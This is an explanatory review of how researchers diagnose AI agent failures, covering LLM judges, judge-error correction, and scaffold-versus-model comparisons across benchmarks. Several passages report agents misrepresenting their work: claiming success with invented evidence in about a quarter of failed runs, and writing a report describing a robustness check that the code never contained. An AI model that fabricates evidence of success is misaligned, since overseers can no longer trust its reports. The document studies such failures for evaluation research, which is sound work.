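Validation must include runs that the scanner did not flag, since otherwise there is no way to estimate how many failures it missed. Kirgis and colleagues add that these runs should not be used to refine the rubric. The refusal example does not fully meet that standard. The scanner got 99.0% of the four-way labels right on 400 samples, but the researchers then used the remaining errors to rewrite a definition and tested the new version on the same samples. They also name GPT-5 as the scanner's model in one sentence and Sonnet 4 in the next, although they advise validating again after changing models. Refusals are fairly easy to recognise,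 so a score of 99% here is weak evidence of how well a scanner would identify bad planning.

### Tools for running the pipeline

AISI and the software company Meridian Labs built Inspect Scout, an open-source tool that runs text searches and language-model scanners on thousands of transcripts in parallel and compares their output with human labels. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout* documentation, it can also import transcripts from other software, including Claude Code, and split transcripts too long for a model's context window.

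Kirgis and colleagues used another tool, Docent, from the research organisation Transluce, to look for faulty tasks in τ-Bench Airline. They gave two language models the full prompt, the transcript, the agent's submission and the reference answer, and asked whether the submission should have passed. They withheld the grader's verdict, which could have biased the models towards finding a mistake by the agent. The researchers then checked all 50 tasks by hand and found faults in 25.

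CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has a tool that sends each transcript to several reviewer models. Each model returns a confidence score from 1 to 10, a reason and the message numbers of the relevant messages. CAISI includes a detection in its reported results if the average confidence score is at least 5.

Models can also help write the categories. For *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), a collection of agent benchmarks, model subagents each read a failed run and described its root cause in one sentence. The researchers grouped these sentences into 16 failure modes. Two panels of three people then labelled 182 held-out runs, and the best model judge reached a pooled kappa of 0.51 against their combined labels. A failure counted as present if either panel reported it, which raises the reference failure rates and makes a cautious judge look worse.

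### Reading the transcript or opening the files

The cheapest design is an LLM judge that labels a transcript in a single call. *CocoaBench* (2026), a benchmark for general digital agents, gives its judge the task, the expected answer, a summary of the run and a shortened log. Most tool outputs are cut to 600 characters, and screenshots are left out. The judge must include any category that even partly matches the failure, and it replies only with category codes. The codes are easy to process, but including partial matches makes false alarms more likely, and the missing text can cause the judge to overlook failures.

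An agent judge can open files and run code. Fei and colleagues compared one with a single-call judge on the 50 ARFT runs that experts had labelled, using Claude Opus 5 for both. The single-call judge received only the transcript. The agent judge also had the files the agent being judged had left behind, any record of scored submissions, the grader's source code and the true answers. It had up to 90 turns and usually 90 minutes per run.

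The agent judge first wrote a report on the problems in the run, without seeing the list of 45 patterns. It had to cite evidence for every problem, such as a line number or an exact value. A program checked each report's length, coverage and evidence, and sent inadequate reports back for another attempt. In a second pass, a judge matched each problem to one pattern or to none.

| Agreement with the experts | Single-call judge | Agent judge |
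|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, 45 patterns | 84.6% | 92.1% |
| Precision, 45 patterns | 70.2% | 85.4% |
| Recall, 45 patterns | 63.5% | 80.7% |
| Kappa, 45 patterns | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| Kappa, four root causes | 0.62 | 0.83 |

Precision is the share of the judge's labels that the experts also gave, and recall is the share of the experts' labels that the judge also gave. If the percentages were calculated over all 2,250 decisions together (45 patterns in 50 runs), the experts recorded about 540 failures. The single-call judge missed about 200 of them and raised about 150 false alarms, while the agent judge missed about 100 and raised about 75.

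Two runs show what the files can add. In one, the agent's report described a robustness check based on a catalogue of 30 environmental annotations and 14 claims about heredity, but the code contained no such catalogue. The benchmark's automated grader, which did not compare the report with the code, gave the run full marks.

In the other run, the agent started training a model in the background and ended its turn, expecting the scaffold to resume it later. The session closed and training stopped. The status file recorded "success" because the software had exited normally, but the training log was empty and there were no predictions. A judge with only the agent's messages might have concluded that training was still going well.

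Fei and colleagues conclude from the comparison that a judge needs file access to detect failures that the transcript doesn't show. This is plausible, but their two judges also differed in their instructions, tools and number of turns. To measure the effect of the files, they would have to run the agent judge with the same instructions but without the files.

The experts had used the same 50 runs to revise the taxonomy, and the agent judge's instructions included nine rules based on mistakes in earlier annotation. The agent judge's kappa could therefore be lower than 0.75 on new runs. The ranking of the two judges is more reliable than either kappa, because both judges were tested on the same familiar runs. A language model also helped compare the judges' labels with the experts', which adds another possible source of error.

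The quality checks may inflate the agent judge's count, as may the instruction to find 25 to 40 problems. A normal report needs at least 28 problems, including ten about execution, and the revision of a rejected report must list at least five more. The minimums are lower for runs with little to analyse, and the second pass can discard problems that fit no pattern.

The validation figures imply that the agent judge recorded about ten patterns per run in the sample, compared with 16 per run across all 800. The sample was chosen to cover all eight combinations of model and scaffold, so its average should have been closer to 16. The judge may have labelled the full collection more liberally, or the published percentages may be averages that don't allow this calculation. Either way, the judge's error rates on the sample may not hold for the full collection.

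### Training small models to copy the labels

TraceML has too many versions of code for people to label, or for an agent judge that takes an hour per run. Yan and colleagues instead had gpt-5.4-mini label a selected set of histories in a fixed format. They then trained two small open models, each with 1.7 billion parameters, to reproduce its labels, a method called distillation in which the large model is the "teacher" and the small ones are "students". One student labels what a version contains, and the other labels what an edit does. The students can process a new run in minutes on one graphics processor.

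| Label | Teacher, repeated | Two different models | Student against teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage of the pipeline (8 categories) | Kappa 0.87 | Kappa 0.80 | F1 0.98 |
| Action (10 categories) | Overlap 0.88 | Overlap 0.64 | F1 0.73 |
| Intent (6 categories) | Kappa 0.83 | Kappa 0.61 | 77% accuracy |
| Magnitude (4 levels) | Kappa 0.92 | Kappa 0.58 | 93% accuracy |

Overlap is the number of labels that two annotators share, divided by the number that either used. F1 combines precision and recall, and is averaged here over the categories. The last column measures how closely the students' labels match the teacher's, whether or not the teacher's are correct.

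Yan and colleagues call intent the weakest label, since the code shows what somebody changed but rarely why. Someone might lower the learning rate to improve a working model, to fix unstable training, or to explore a new setting. Judging magnitude, by contrast, only requires seeing how much code changed.

But magnitude is less reliable than intent when measured by agreement between two different models, with a kappa of 0.58 compared with 0.61. The intent figure counts unreadable answers as disagreements, and rises to 0.72 without them. The models may have drawn the line between small and medium edits in different places, each applying its own line consistently. That would explain why the teacher agreed with itself so well on magnitude.

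When people audited 100 edits, they agreed with 81% of the intent labels. Merging the six categories into three raised agreement only to 83%, so most of the disagreements were about the broad purpose of an edit rather than the choice between neighbouring categories. Yan and colleagues report a kappa of 0.68, but they give it for the 81% agreement in one place and the 83% in another.

gpt-5.4-mini was both the teacher and the model inside the agents, so it might interpret its own code differently from code that people wrote. The audit is somewhat reassuring, with agreement of 80% on 40 human edits, 85% on 40 Codex edits and 75% on 20 MLEvolve edits. But these samples are too small to rule out differences of ten percentage points or more, and the kinds of mistake could differ even if agreement were equal.

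Yan and colleagues also checked the debugging gap between people and agents without using the intent labels. Edits that explicitly fix an error made up 11.1% of human edits and 1.5% of Codex's, which supports the finding.

### Correcting a failure rate for the judge's mistakes

Even a fairly accurate judge can give a misleading failure rate. The size of the distortion depends on the judge's sensitivity, which is another name for recall, and its specificity, the share of runs without the failure that the judge correctly leaves unlabelled. The observed rate is the sum of the failures it finds and its false alarms:

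observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 labels 12% of runs as "leaked test data", the corrected rate is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.75, or 9.3%. Out of 1,000 runs, about 93 have the failure. The judge labels about 75 of these correctly and mislabels about 45 others, so more than a third of its 120 labels are wrong.

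The direction of the error depends on how common the failure is. If no run had leaked data, this judge would still flag 5% of runs. When a failure is common, misses outnumber false alarms, and an observed rate of 60% would mean a true rate of 73%. At a true rate of 20%, misses and false alarms cancel out, so the observed rate is also 20%, although many individual labels are wrong.

The correction requires error rates for the specific failure, because averages over a taxonomy can give impossible results. ARFT's agent judge has an average sensitivity of 0.81 and, by the earlier calculation, a specificity of about 0.96. Even if every run contained a given failure, a judge with these rates would report it in only 81% of runs. But the judge reported "uncorrected self-awareness" in 82.5% of runs, so the average rates cannot apply to that pattern. Fei and colleagues publish no error rates for individual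 patterns and acknowledge that their failure rates include an unknown amount of judge error.

Measuring sensitivity and specificity takes many labelled runs. If a failure affects 10% of a 50-run sample, only five runs can be used to measure sensitivity, and each one changes the estimate by 20 percentage points. The other 45 runs measure specificity, and one extra false alarm lowers it by about two points. In the leaked-data example, a drop in specificity from 0.95 to 0.93 reduces the corrected rate from 9.3% to 6.8%.

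How researchers choose the validation runs also matters. Suppose they check 100 runs that the judge flagged for leaked data and 100 that it did not. They would expect to find about 62 real failures in the first group and two in the second. Flagged runs make up half of this sample but only 12% of the collection, so these counts do not mean that the judge finds 62 out of 64 failures. Researchers should weight each group's failure rate by its share of the collection, which again gives an overall failure rate of 0.12 × 62% + 0.88 × 2.1% = 9.3%.

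### When the judge makes more mistakes on one model

If a judge has the same error rates on two models, it still ranks them correctly. With a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, the observed difference is 75% of the true one, so a drop in the failure rate from 30% to 20% would appear as a drop from 27.5% to 20%.

This no longer holds if the judge's error rates differ between models. Suppose model A has a true failure rate of 20% and model B has 15%. The judge has the error rates above on A, but its specificity falls to 0.85 on B, perhaps because B writes long self-criticisms that it misclassifies as admissions of failure. The observed failure rate is then 20% for A and about 25% for B, so the better model looks worse. Adding more runs would not correct this error, and would make people more confident in the wrong ranking.

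Differences of this kind are likely when models write differently. Dubois and colleagues noticed that refusals varied in wording, especially between model generations, so their keyword search could have found more refusals in one generation than in another. Shortening tool outputs, as *CocoaBench* does, removes more evidence from runs by a model that prints long logs. Judges may also favour models from their own family. *iOSWorld* (2026), a benchmark for phone agents, tested this on 32 human-checked runs by GPT-5.4 Mini. A Gemini judge agreed with people slightly better than a GPT judge did, but 32 runs are too few to show whether model family caused the difference.

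Researchers can deal with this by having people label a sample of runs from every model they compare, without knowing which model produced each one, and then correcting each model's failure rate separately. They need labels from every model because labels on one model's runs don't measure the judge's errors on another's. The extra labeling adds to the cost, and the correction widens the margin of error.

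### Objections to automated labels

Models can overlook evidence in the middle of long transcripts, and some ARFT logs exceed four million characters. Fei and colleagues say that a general request for criticism tends to produce comments on whatever stands out near the end. They therefore require the judge to write a section on each stage and give it tools for searching the log. Dubois and colleagues suggest splitting transcripts into smaller parts. This works for a crash or a failed tool call, but a judge could miss a contradiction between steps that it sees separately. In the invented run on leaf diseases, for example, the brief at step 2 asked for names, but the agent saved numbers at step 14.

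Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for a specific behaviour in a limited stretch of text is much easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps, so a model can be a poor agent and still a competent judge. Their argument is convincing for narrow questions, but finding a root cause can require following the whole run. Dubois and colleagues list the effect of transcript length on reliability as an open question.

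Judges can also give a plausible explanation for a failure that had another cause. In *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (2026), a judge was 92% accurate at deciding whether an agent's answer was correct, but 85% accurate at choosing among three reasons why an answer was wrong. Requiring judges to give line numbers and quotations helps expose invented events, but a judge can still quote a real mistake that did not affect the outcome.

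*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) compares where judges locate the decisive mistake in a run with changes in the agent's chance of success. Claude Opus 5.5 labelled 30 failed runs and ten successful ones. It correctly found no decisive mistake in the successful runs, but it also found none in 11 of the failed runs. In the other 19, only one of its choices fell in the interval where the outcome was decided, while three came earlier and 15 came later. Most of the choices made by a human annotator with a software background also came after the chance of success had fallen or where it did not change.

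This makes agreement a weak test of whether a judge has found the cause. Taking a majority vote among several models doesn't solve the problem if they share a weakness. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) ran five judging methods on 931 phone-agent runs and collected the cases where at least four were wrong, so a majority vote would also be wrong.

Human validation can similarly fail to reveal missing evidence. For *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools and images, three experts labelled 100 runs using the same information as the judge. This is a fair test of whether the judge interprets the evidence as an expert would, but it doesn't test whether the evidence is complete.

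Kirgis and colleagues also consider the objection that checking a judge leads to an endless series of checks. They answer that log analysis is useful even when imperfect. Checking against human labels ends the series, though the experts who write the labels also disagree. ARFT's experts reached a kappa of 0.85 with one another and the agent judge scored 0.75, so by that measure the judge has only limited room to improve.

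Time is a more practical limit. ARFT's agent judge could take up to 1,200 hours to annotate 800 runs at the nominal 90 minutes each, although it can work on several runs at once. That is several times the human annotation time estimated from *AgentRx*. Critics argue an evaluator with a fixed budget might learn more from extra runs or tasks. Kirgis and colleagues think reading a small number of logs closely is usually more useful. They are probably right when nobody yet knows why the agents are failing, since more scores alone would not explain it.

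Simple programs can do some of the classification. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied whether agents that had failed admitted it or claimed success. Text matching agreed with a human on 91.5% of 200 runs, compared with 83.5% for GPT-5. The sample favours text matching, because the researchers used its labels to choose the runs and left out those it classed as ambiguous. Even so, agents often announce success in predictable words, and a search for those words costs almost nothing to run. A similar search failed in the refusal example because the wording varied too much. Testing both methods on a few hundred human-labelled runs would show which labels need a language model.

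## Separating the model from its scaffold, tools and environment

A label such as "stopped early" or "invalid submission" describes what happened in a run, but the same model might not have failed that way in another scaffold or on another machine. To test this, researchers keep part of the set-up fixed, change the rest and compare the results.

### One model in three scaffolds

Chan and colleagues ran GPT-4o on MLE-bench in AIDE, OpenHands and MLAB. Their published rates divide the attempts into four outcomes.

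| Outcome of GPT-4o's attempts | AIDE | OpenHands | MLAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| No submission | 29.3% | 40.9% | 34.4% |
| Invalid submission | 15.8% | 7.1% | 21.3% |
| Valid submission, no medal | 46.2% | 47.6% | 43.5% |
| Medal | 8.7% | 4.4% | 0.8% |

GPT-4o failed in different ways depending on the scaffold. In OpenHands it often submitted nothing, but only 12% of the files it did submit were invalid, compared with 22% in AIDE and 32% in MLAB. Annotators would probably have described a model that gets formats wrong if they had seen it only in MLAB, and one that submits nothing if they had seen it only in OpenHands.

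AIDE, OpenHands and MLAB had similar rates of valid submissions (54.9%, 52.0% and 44.3%), so validity explains little of the difference in their medal rates. About 16% of AIDE's valid submissions won a medal, compared with 8% of OpenHands's and 2% of MLAB's. If MLAB had matched AIDE's validity rate without producing better models, its medal rate would have risen only from 0.8% to about 1.0%.

AIDE and OpenHands differ in medal rate by 4.3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 7 points. The interval is this wide mainly because OpenHands had only three runs per competition, compared with 36 for AIDE.

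Changing the scaffold mattered about as much as changing the model. Moving GPT-4o from MLAB to AIDE raised its medal rate by 7.9 percentage points, and replacing GPT-4o with o1-preview in AIDE raised it by 8.2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B did worse than both in AIDE, with medal rates of 7.6% and 3.0%.

These results don't show which feature of AIDE helped. Its developers built it for Kaggle competitions, and it both prompts the model until time runs out and keeps a tree of up to 500 candidate solutions.

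### Changing one part of a scaffold

Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, tested AIDE's components separately. They describe an agent as a search policy plus a set of operators. The search policy chooses which earlier solution to work on next, and the operators are the prompted steps that draft, debug or improve a solution. AIDE's policy is greedy, meaning it always continues from the most promising candidate. The experiments used MLE-bench Lite, the benchmark's 22 easiest competitions.

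Toledo and colleagues kept AIDE's operators but replaced its greedy search policy with Monte Carlo tree search, which sometimes explores less promising branches. The medal rate barely changed at any of the three levels of exploration they tried. An evolutionary search, which keeps a population of solutions and combines them, did no better, and removing AIDE's memory of earlier attempts made almost no difference. So a different policy might not have helped a greedy agent that spent a whole run refining one mediocre idea, even though an annotator could reasonably blame the search policy.

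Changing the operators had more effect. With the greedy policy fixed, a new set of operators raised the medal rate from 39.8% to 45.5%. The new prompts call for simple solutions first and more complex ones later. When drafting or improving, the model sees only solutions that branched from the same point, which encourages variety. When debugging, it sees all the earlier repair attempts, so it is less likely to undo and redo the same fix. The prompts also encourage longer reasoning, and the model produced about twice as much text.

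The 5.7-point gain therefore combines several changes, and some of it may come from the extra reasoning. Adding tree search to the new operators brought the best medal rate to 47%, so the search policy contributed little even then. *FML-bench* (2026) reports a similar result from comparing six agents on 18 machine-learning research tasks, with each agent's strategy separated from the software that executes its experiments. A simple greedy agent nearly matched the best tree search.

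Toledo and colleagues also found a kind of failure that a normal transcript would not reveal. The agent scores its candidates on validation data, and the scaffold submits the one that scores best. If the scaffold had picked the candidate that scored best on the hidden test data, the medal rate would have been 9 to 11.6 points higher. In those extra cases, the agent had produced a medal-winning solution, but the scaffold submitted a different one.

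An annotator who saw only the submitted solution could blame the model for weak modelling when the scaffold had not selected a better candidate that was available. The gap in test score between the submitted solution and the best candidate is an upper limit on what a better selection rule could recover, because no real agent can select by test score and the best of many test scores is partly luck.

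### The same agent on a different machine

Researchers can test the environment in the same way. Chan and colleagues ran GPT-4o in AIDE without a graphics processor, and it won medals in 9.1% of attempts, compared with 8.7% on the standard machine. Adding a second graphics processor did not clearly help either. This agent evidently gained little from the hardware, but an agent that trained larger models might do much worse without it.

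The environment as a whole can also greatly affect results. Toledo and colleagues later ran their own version of AIDE with o1-preview in new software, AIRA-dojo. Its medal rate on the easiest competitions was 45.9%, compared with the 35.2% originally published. This 10.7-point gain is nearly twice that from the new operators.

The machine had also changed, from one with an A10 graphics processor and 440 GB of main memory to one with a much faster H200 but only 100 GB. Toledo and colleagues credit their environment with the improvement, but the faster processor, the software and details of their AIDE version could all have contributed. GPT-4o's results don't rule out the processor as a cause, because o1-preview may have written code that made better use of it.

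Such differences can reverse a comparison between models. In AIRA-dojo, AIDE scored 45.9% with o1-preview and 39.8% with a later model. The later model would look better if its score were compared with o1-preview's published 35.2%.

The time limit matters too. The agents that Toledo and colleagues compared had similar medal rates after ten hours, and clear differences appeared only after about 19 hours. In longer runs, AIDE levelled off, while the greedy agent with the new operators reached a medal rate of about 53% before it began to overfit. Someone running a ten-hour benchmark could have concluded that the operators made little difference.

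### When a gain cannot be divided

Suppose an old model in scaffold A succeeds in 10% of runs, and a new model in scaffold B succeeds in 45%. Dividing the 35-point gain between model and scaffold also requires the success rates of the other two combinations, which are 30% and 40% in this invented example.

| Success rate | Scaffold A | Scaffold B |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10% | 30% |
| New model | 40% | 45% |

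If the scaffold changes first, success rises by 20 points, and the new model then adds 15. If the model changes first, it adds 30 points, and the scaffold then adds 5. Both calculations are correct. Averaging them credits the model with 22.5 points and the scaffold with 12.5, but averaging is only a convention.

A new model and a new scaffold can solve the same problem. For example, scaffold B might prompt an agent to continue whenever it tries to stop early. That would help the old model a great deal, but do little for a new model that rarely stops early. If the old model stopped early in scaffold A, switching to either the new model or scaffold B would have kept the run going, so the transcript cannot show whether the model or the scaffold was at fault.

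Sometimes a model and its scaffold strengthen each other. *MARS* (2026) reports results on MLE-bench competitions for two Gemini models in two scaffolds, the second from AIRA-dojo, all in one environment.

| Scaffold | Model | Medal | Valid submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.6% | 68.9% |
| AIDE | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 17.8% | 55.6% |
| AIRA-dojo | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.0% | 82.2% |
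| AIRA-dojo | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 31.1% | 97.8% |

The percentages are consistent with 45 attempts per combination, which would mean 7, 8, 9 and 14 medals. The newer model gained one medal in AIDE and five in AIRA-dojo. These numbers are small enough that the difference could be due to chance.

The results for valid submissions are more convincing. In AIDE, the newer model failed to produce a valid file in 44.4% of attempts, compared with 31.1% for the older one, but in AIRA-dojo it failed in only 2.2%, compared with 17.8%. Which model produces valid files more reliably therefore depends on the scaffold, and an average over both scaffolds would hide this.

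### Seven models in three scaffolds

The largest comparison of this kind covers general command-line work, with few tasks that resemble machine-learning engineering. *Failure as a Process* tested all 21 combinations of seven models from 2025 and three scaffolds on tasks from the Terminal-Bench benchmark. The scaffolds were MiniSWE, which is lightweight; OpenHands, which has a wide range of tools; and Terminus2, which gives the model a continuous terminal session.

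The final dataset has 1,794 runs on 89 tasks, and 1,184 of those runs failed. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted labels for each run, and two people then checked the drafts against the full transcript. They agreed well on root causes, with a kappa of 0.83. Both had seen the same draft, though, so two people labeling without one would probably have agreed less.

The annotators marked three points in each failed run: the error that led to the failure, the step after which the agent never recovered, and the first visible sign of failure. Their median positions were about steps 7, 12 and 16, respectively, and the median run length was 27 steps. In half of the runs, at most one step separated the error from the point of no recovery.

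In one run, GPT-5 in Terminus2 tried to enter a repository's folder at step 2, but the command failed without printing anything. The agent assumed it had worked and built a website in the wrong folder. The annotators judged that by step 6 the agent could no longer recover, but the first error message appeared only at step 23, when Git reported that the folder was not a repository.

The root-cause labels describe what triggered the first of these three points.

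| Root cause | Share of failed runs | Most common type |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic: the agent had the information it needed but ignored, forgot or misread it | 57.9% | Acting on an unchecked assumption (30.7%) |
| Competence: the agent lacked the knowledge or skill | 32.8% | Missing knowledge of a subject or tool (24.0%) |
| Environment: something outside the agent blocked it | 9.4% | External blocker (8.8%) |

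Errors were also common in successful runs, and 71% of these runs recovered from at least one. Visible error signals appeared about equally often in successful and failed runs, but the agent responded in time to at least one signal in 92% of successful runs and 37% of failed runs. In 24% of failed runs, the agent spent most of the run after the point of no recovery repairing the wrong problem. These runs accounted for 39% of all wasted steps. In 26% of failed runs, the agent claimed success with invented evidence, usually after recovery had become impossible. An annotator could easily label such a run "fabrication" even when an earlier mistake had already decided the outcome.

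The next table gives the pass rate for each combination, followed by the share of its failures with an epistemic root cause.

| Model | MiniSWE | OpenHands | Terminus2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 34% / 49% | 45% / 51% | 39% / 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 35% / 64% | 35% / 57% | 40% / 80% |
| Devstral 2 | 36% / 59% | 31% / 52% | 41% / 57% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 27% / 58% | 35% / 64% | 43% / 64% |
| Kimi K2 | 33% / 62% | 31% / 51% | 33% / 59% |
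| Qwen3 Coder | 29% / 60% | 31% / 44% | 29% / 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19% / 57% | 30% / 62% | 40% / 58% |

The models' ranking changes with the scaffold. GPT-5 did best in OpenHands but came fifth in Terminus2. Gemini was last by a wide margin in MiniSWE but slightly outperformed GPT-5 in Terminus2. Gemini's pass rate varied by 21 points between scaffolds, compared with two points for Kimi and Qwen.

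Many of the smaller differences may be due to chance. Each combination has only about 85 runs, so the pass rates of equally good systems could vary with a standard deviation of up to about 5 points. The 21 observed rates have a standard deviation of 6 points. The averages for each scaffold are more reliable: 30% for MiniSWE, 34% for OpenHands and 38% for Terminus2.

Epistemic errors were the largest group in every combination, with shares from 44% to 80%. The study doesn't break down error timing or recovery by combination, so it is unclear whether those patterns held as widely.

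The share of failures that are epistemic can also stay stable while the failure rate changes. For Gemini, this share was nearly the same in MiniSWE (57%) and Terminus2 (58%), but Gemini failed much less often in Terminus2, so epistemic failures fell from about 46% to 35% of all its runs. When Claude moved from OpenHands to Terminus2, its epistemic failures rose from about 37% to 48% of runs, while its other failures fell from 28% to 12%. The change of scaffold seems to have reduced all kinds of failure for Gemini but changed the mix for Claude, although these estimates are also rough.

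A failure labeled epistemic is not necessarily the model's fault. The label covers forgetting a stated requirement, which can happen because the scaffold removed the requirement from the prompt. The agent in the wrong folder made an unchecked assumption, but a terminal that displayed the current folder after each command might have exposed the mistake immediately.

The 9.4% figure for environment failures almost certainly underestimates the rate across all runs. Of 5,040 planned runs, 1,197 ended abnormally or never finished, mainly because of problems with the infrastructure or the testing software. The researchers excluded these runs, then kept only tasks with results for all 21 combinations, and lost another 75 runs to failed executions. The losses must have been concentrated in particular tasks, since random losses at that rate would have left almost no task with a complete set of results.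 The 89 remaining tasks are therefore probably the ones with the most reliable environments.

*Failure as a Process* describes its comparisons as observational rather than causal, but pairing every model with every scaffold reveals reversals that a comparison in a single scaffold would miss.

### Does ARFT show that the models are at fault?

Fei and colleagues conclude from ARFT that research agents' main weakness lies in the models. In all eight combinations of model and scaffold, agents fail to check their results, to act on the flaws they find and to question their methods. They reason that a problem caused by one scaffold should not appear in the others.

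They also write that running one model in several scaffolds separates failures caused by the model from failures caused by the scaffold. But no model in their list of combinations ran in more than one scaffold. Six models ran in Claude Code, gpt-5-mini ran only in OpenAI's Codex, and gemini-3.5-flash ran only in Google's Gemini CLI. If gpt-5-mini has an unusual failure, it could come from the model, from Codex or from the combination.

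The same patterns appeared in the other two scaffolds, which suggests that a quirk of Claude Code didn't cause all of them. But a feature shared by all three scaffolds could also have produced these patterns, and so could the task. Every agent had to work through the same research stages and review its own report, with fixed limits on time and tokens. Fei and colleagues acknowledge that these limits may have contributed to early stopping and shallow searches.

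Some of the explanations Fei and colleagues offer point to the set-up. They note that nothing in the system requires the report to change after a self-review, and suggest that the system could reject a report until the agent fixes either the result or the claim. They also link the similar rate of shortcuts across systems to the open-ended tasks, which have no external check on the method. These explanations do not rule out a weakness in the models as well, and Fei and colleagues say they did not test whether a better surrounding system would help.

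Their best argument for blaming the model is that a scaffold can check a report against a log but can't compare a hypothesis with an alternative the agent never thought of. However, a scaffold can ask the model for alternatives. The operators that Toledo and colleagues designed show the model its other attempts partly to make it try something different. If such prompts produced good second hypotheses, the scaffold would have failed to use an ability the model already had.

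ARFT is better evidence about differences between models because six of them ran in the same scaffold. Within Claude Code, the judge recorded about 14 failure patterns per run for Claude Opus 4.8 and 18 for Qwen3.7-max. Scaffold differences can't explain this gap, though the judge's errors could explain some of it.

The same two models had very different rates of undelivered files within one scaffold, Claude Code, so the model must be part of the cause, at least through how well it works with that scaffold. This weakens another conclusion by Fei and colleagues, who attribute crashes and missing files to how the system is built.

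Testing three models in all three scaffolds would show whether the patterns depend on the model or the scaffold. This would take nine combinations, only one more than Fei and colleagues ran. They would also have to vary the instructions to find out how much the task set-up contributes.

### Faults in tools, environments and graders

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran nine models on nine agent benchmarks, with 21,730 runs in total. Scaffolds built for a specific benchmark beat a general-purpose one in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of published research, and in 11 of 12 on a set of software repairs. In web navigation, Claude models did better with the BrowserUse scaffold, while OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct.

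One of their comparisons changes the model as well as the scaffold. To show how much scaffolds affect cost, they compare GPT-5 in SeeAct, which cost $171, with Claude Sonnet 4 in BrowserUse, which cost $1,577. Accuracy differed by only two percentage points. Because both the model and the scaffold changed, the ninefold difference in cost could come from either.

Even keeping the model fixed can be difficult. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace a model's weights without changing its name. Others may serve versions with different numerical precision under the same name. An update to OpenAI's API broke several scaffolds by removing a setting they relied on. In a rerun after such an update, a failure caused by the scaffold could look like a failure of the model.

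Kapoor and colleagues used language models to search 1,634 transcripts from three benchmarks, including CORE-Bench Hard, for barriers outside the agent's control, such as a crashing browser, an unavailable file or a missing software package. They found at least one such barrier in about 40% of failed tasks. The barriers did not necessarily cause those failures, because an agent may get around a missing package and fail later for another reason. Kirgis and colleagues recommend comparing how often a problem appears in successful and failed runs before linking it to the outcome, though even a large difference would not prove that the problem caused the failures.

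Sometimes two parts of the set-up contradict each other. In one web benchmark, the task instructions were to return an empty answer if the agent could not find the information, while the scaffold's instructions were to return an answer and mark it as unsuccessful. Some models explained why they were abstaining, and the grader counted the explanation as a wrong answer. "Failed to follow instructions" would be a misleading label for these runs, because the agent could not follow both sets of instructions.

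A faulty scaffold can also raise scores. Kapoor and colleagues found from their logs that the official example-based scaffold for τ-Bench Airline contained examples from the benchmark itself. They had already finished running the scaffold and had to discard its results.

In *Aegis*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) tested the environment's contribution to failures by changing the environment while keeping the agent and model fixed. Their tasks involved customer service, files and medical records. After studying 142 failed runs, they made the tools return more information, report changes in the agent's position, and do some of the calculations and rule checks. They also grouped tool calls that usually follow one another. Average success rates on held-out tasks rose by between 6.7% and 12.5%.

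Improving an agent's environment can prevent failures, but that doesn't show the old environment was faulty. Telling the agent which folder it is in removes an obstacle, whereas having a tool rank flights by price does part of the agent's work. A model that ranked the flights wrongly before would still make the same mistake elsewhere.

Failures caused by flawed tasks are easier to attribute to the benchmark. Kirgis and colleagues classified the faults in the 25 defective τ-Bench Airline tasks: nine had reference answers that conflicted with the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. They measured how often agents would succeed in all five attempts at a task. Excluding the defective tasks raised the average for 13 agents from 20.8% to 40.0%.

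The two averages imply a rate of about 1.6% on the defective tasks, so nearly all of the apparent failures there are weak evidence about the agents' abilities. But the agents would not necessarily score 40.0% on a repaired benchmark, because the researchers looked first at tasks that almost every agent failed, and some of these might still be hard after repair.

A faulty grader can affect a score even when the task is sound. Kirgis and colleagues cite a scoring bug in HCAST, METR's collection of software tasks, that caused a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On CORE-Bench, the grader accepted too narrow a range of numerical results, which caused a 17% underestimate for Claude Opus 4.5. An annotator who knew only that these runs were marked as failures would look for a mistake by the agent, and would usually find one in a long transcript.

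## Testing a diagnosis by changing something and running the agent again

Suppose an annotator labels the invented run on leaf diseases "poor planning". The label is a hypothesis. It explains the failure only if better planning would have prevented it, and a transcript records only what happened. Researchers can test the label by removing the supposed cause and checking whether the failure disappears. For example, they could make the agent estimate its memory use before training. They can also recreate the cause in a different task and check whether the agent fails in the same way.

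Both tests need a comparison with unchanged runs, because the same agent can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Researchers also have to check that the failure they named became rarer, since a higher score alone doesn't confirm a diagnosis. For example, a planning prompt might raise the score only by reminding the agent about file formats, without improving its planning.

### Repairing a single step

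The most direct test of a diagnosis is the replace-and-rerun procedure that *ReCast* uses to define a decisive error. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies this test to teams of agents on general assistant tasks by editing a plan or an instruction. The edits turned 18% to 28% of failed attempts into successes and confirmed or refuted 30% to 60% of the hypotheses about why attempts failed. A second failure refutes a hypothesis only if the agents carried out the edited instruction, so some reruns are inconclusive.

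Ma and colleagues also found that several edits could each rescue the same run. When they reviewed 29 human labels from Who&When, they considered 14 uncertain. In nine of those cases, the agents had tried several plans, each with its own mistake, so there was no single decisive error.

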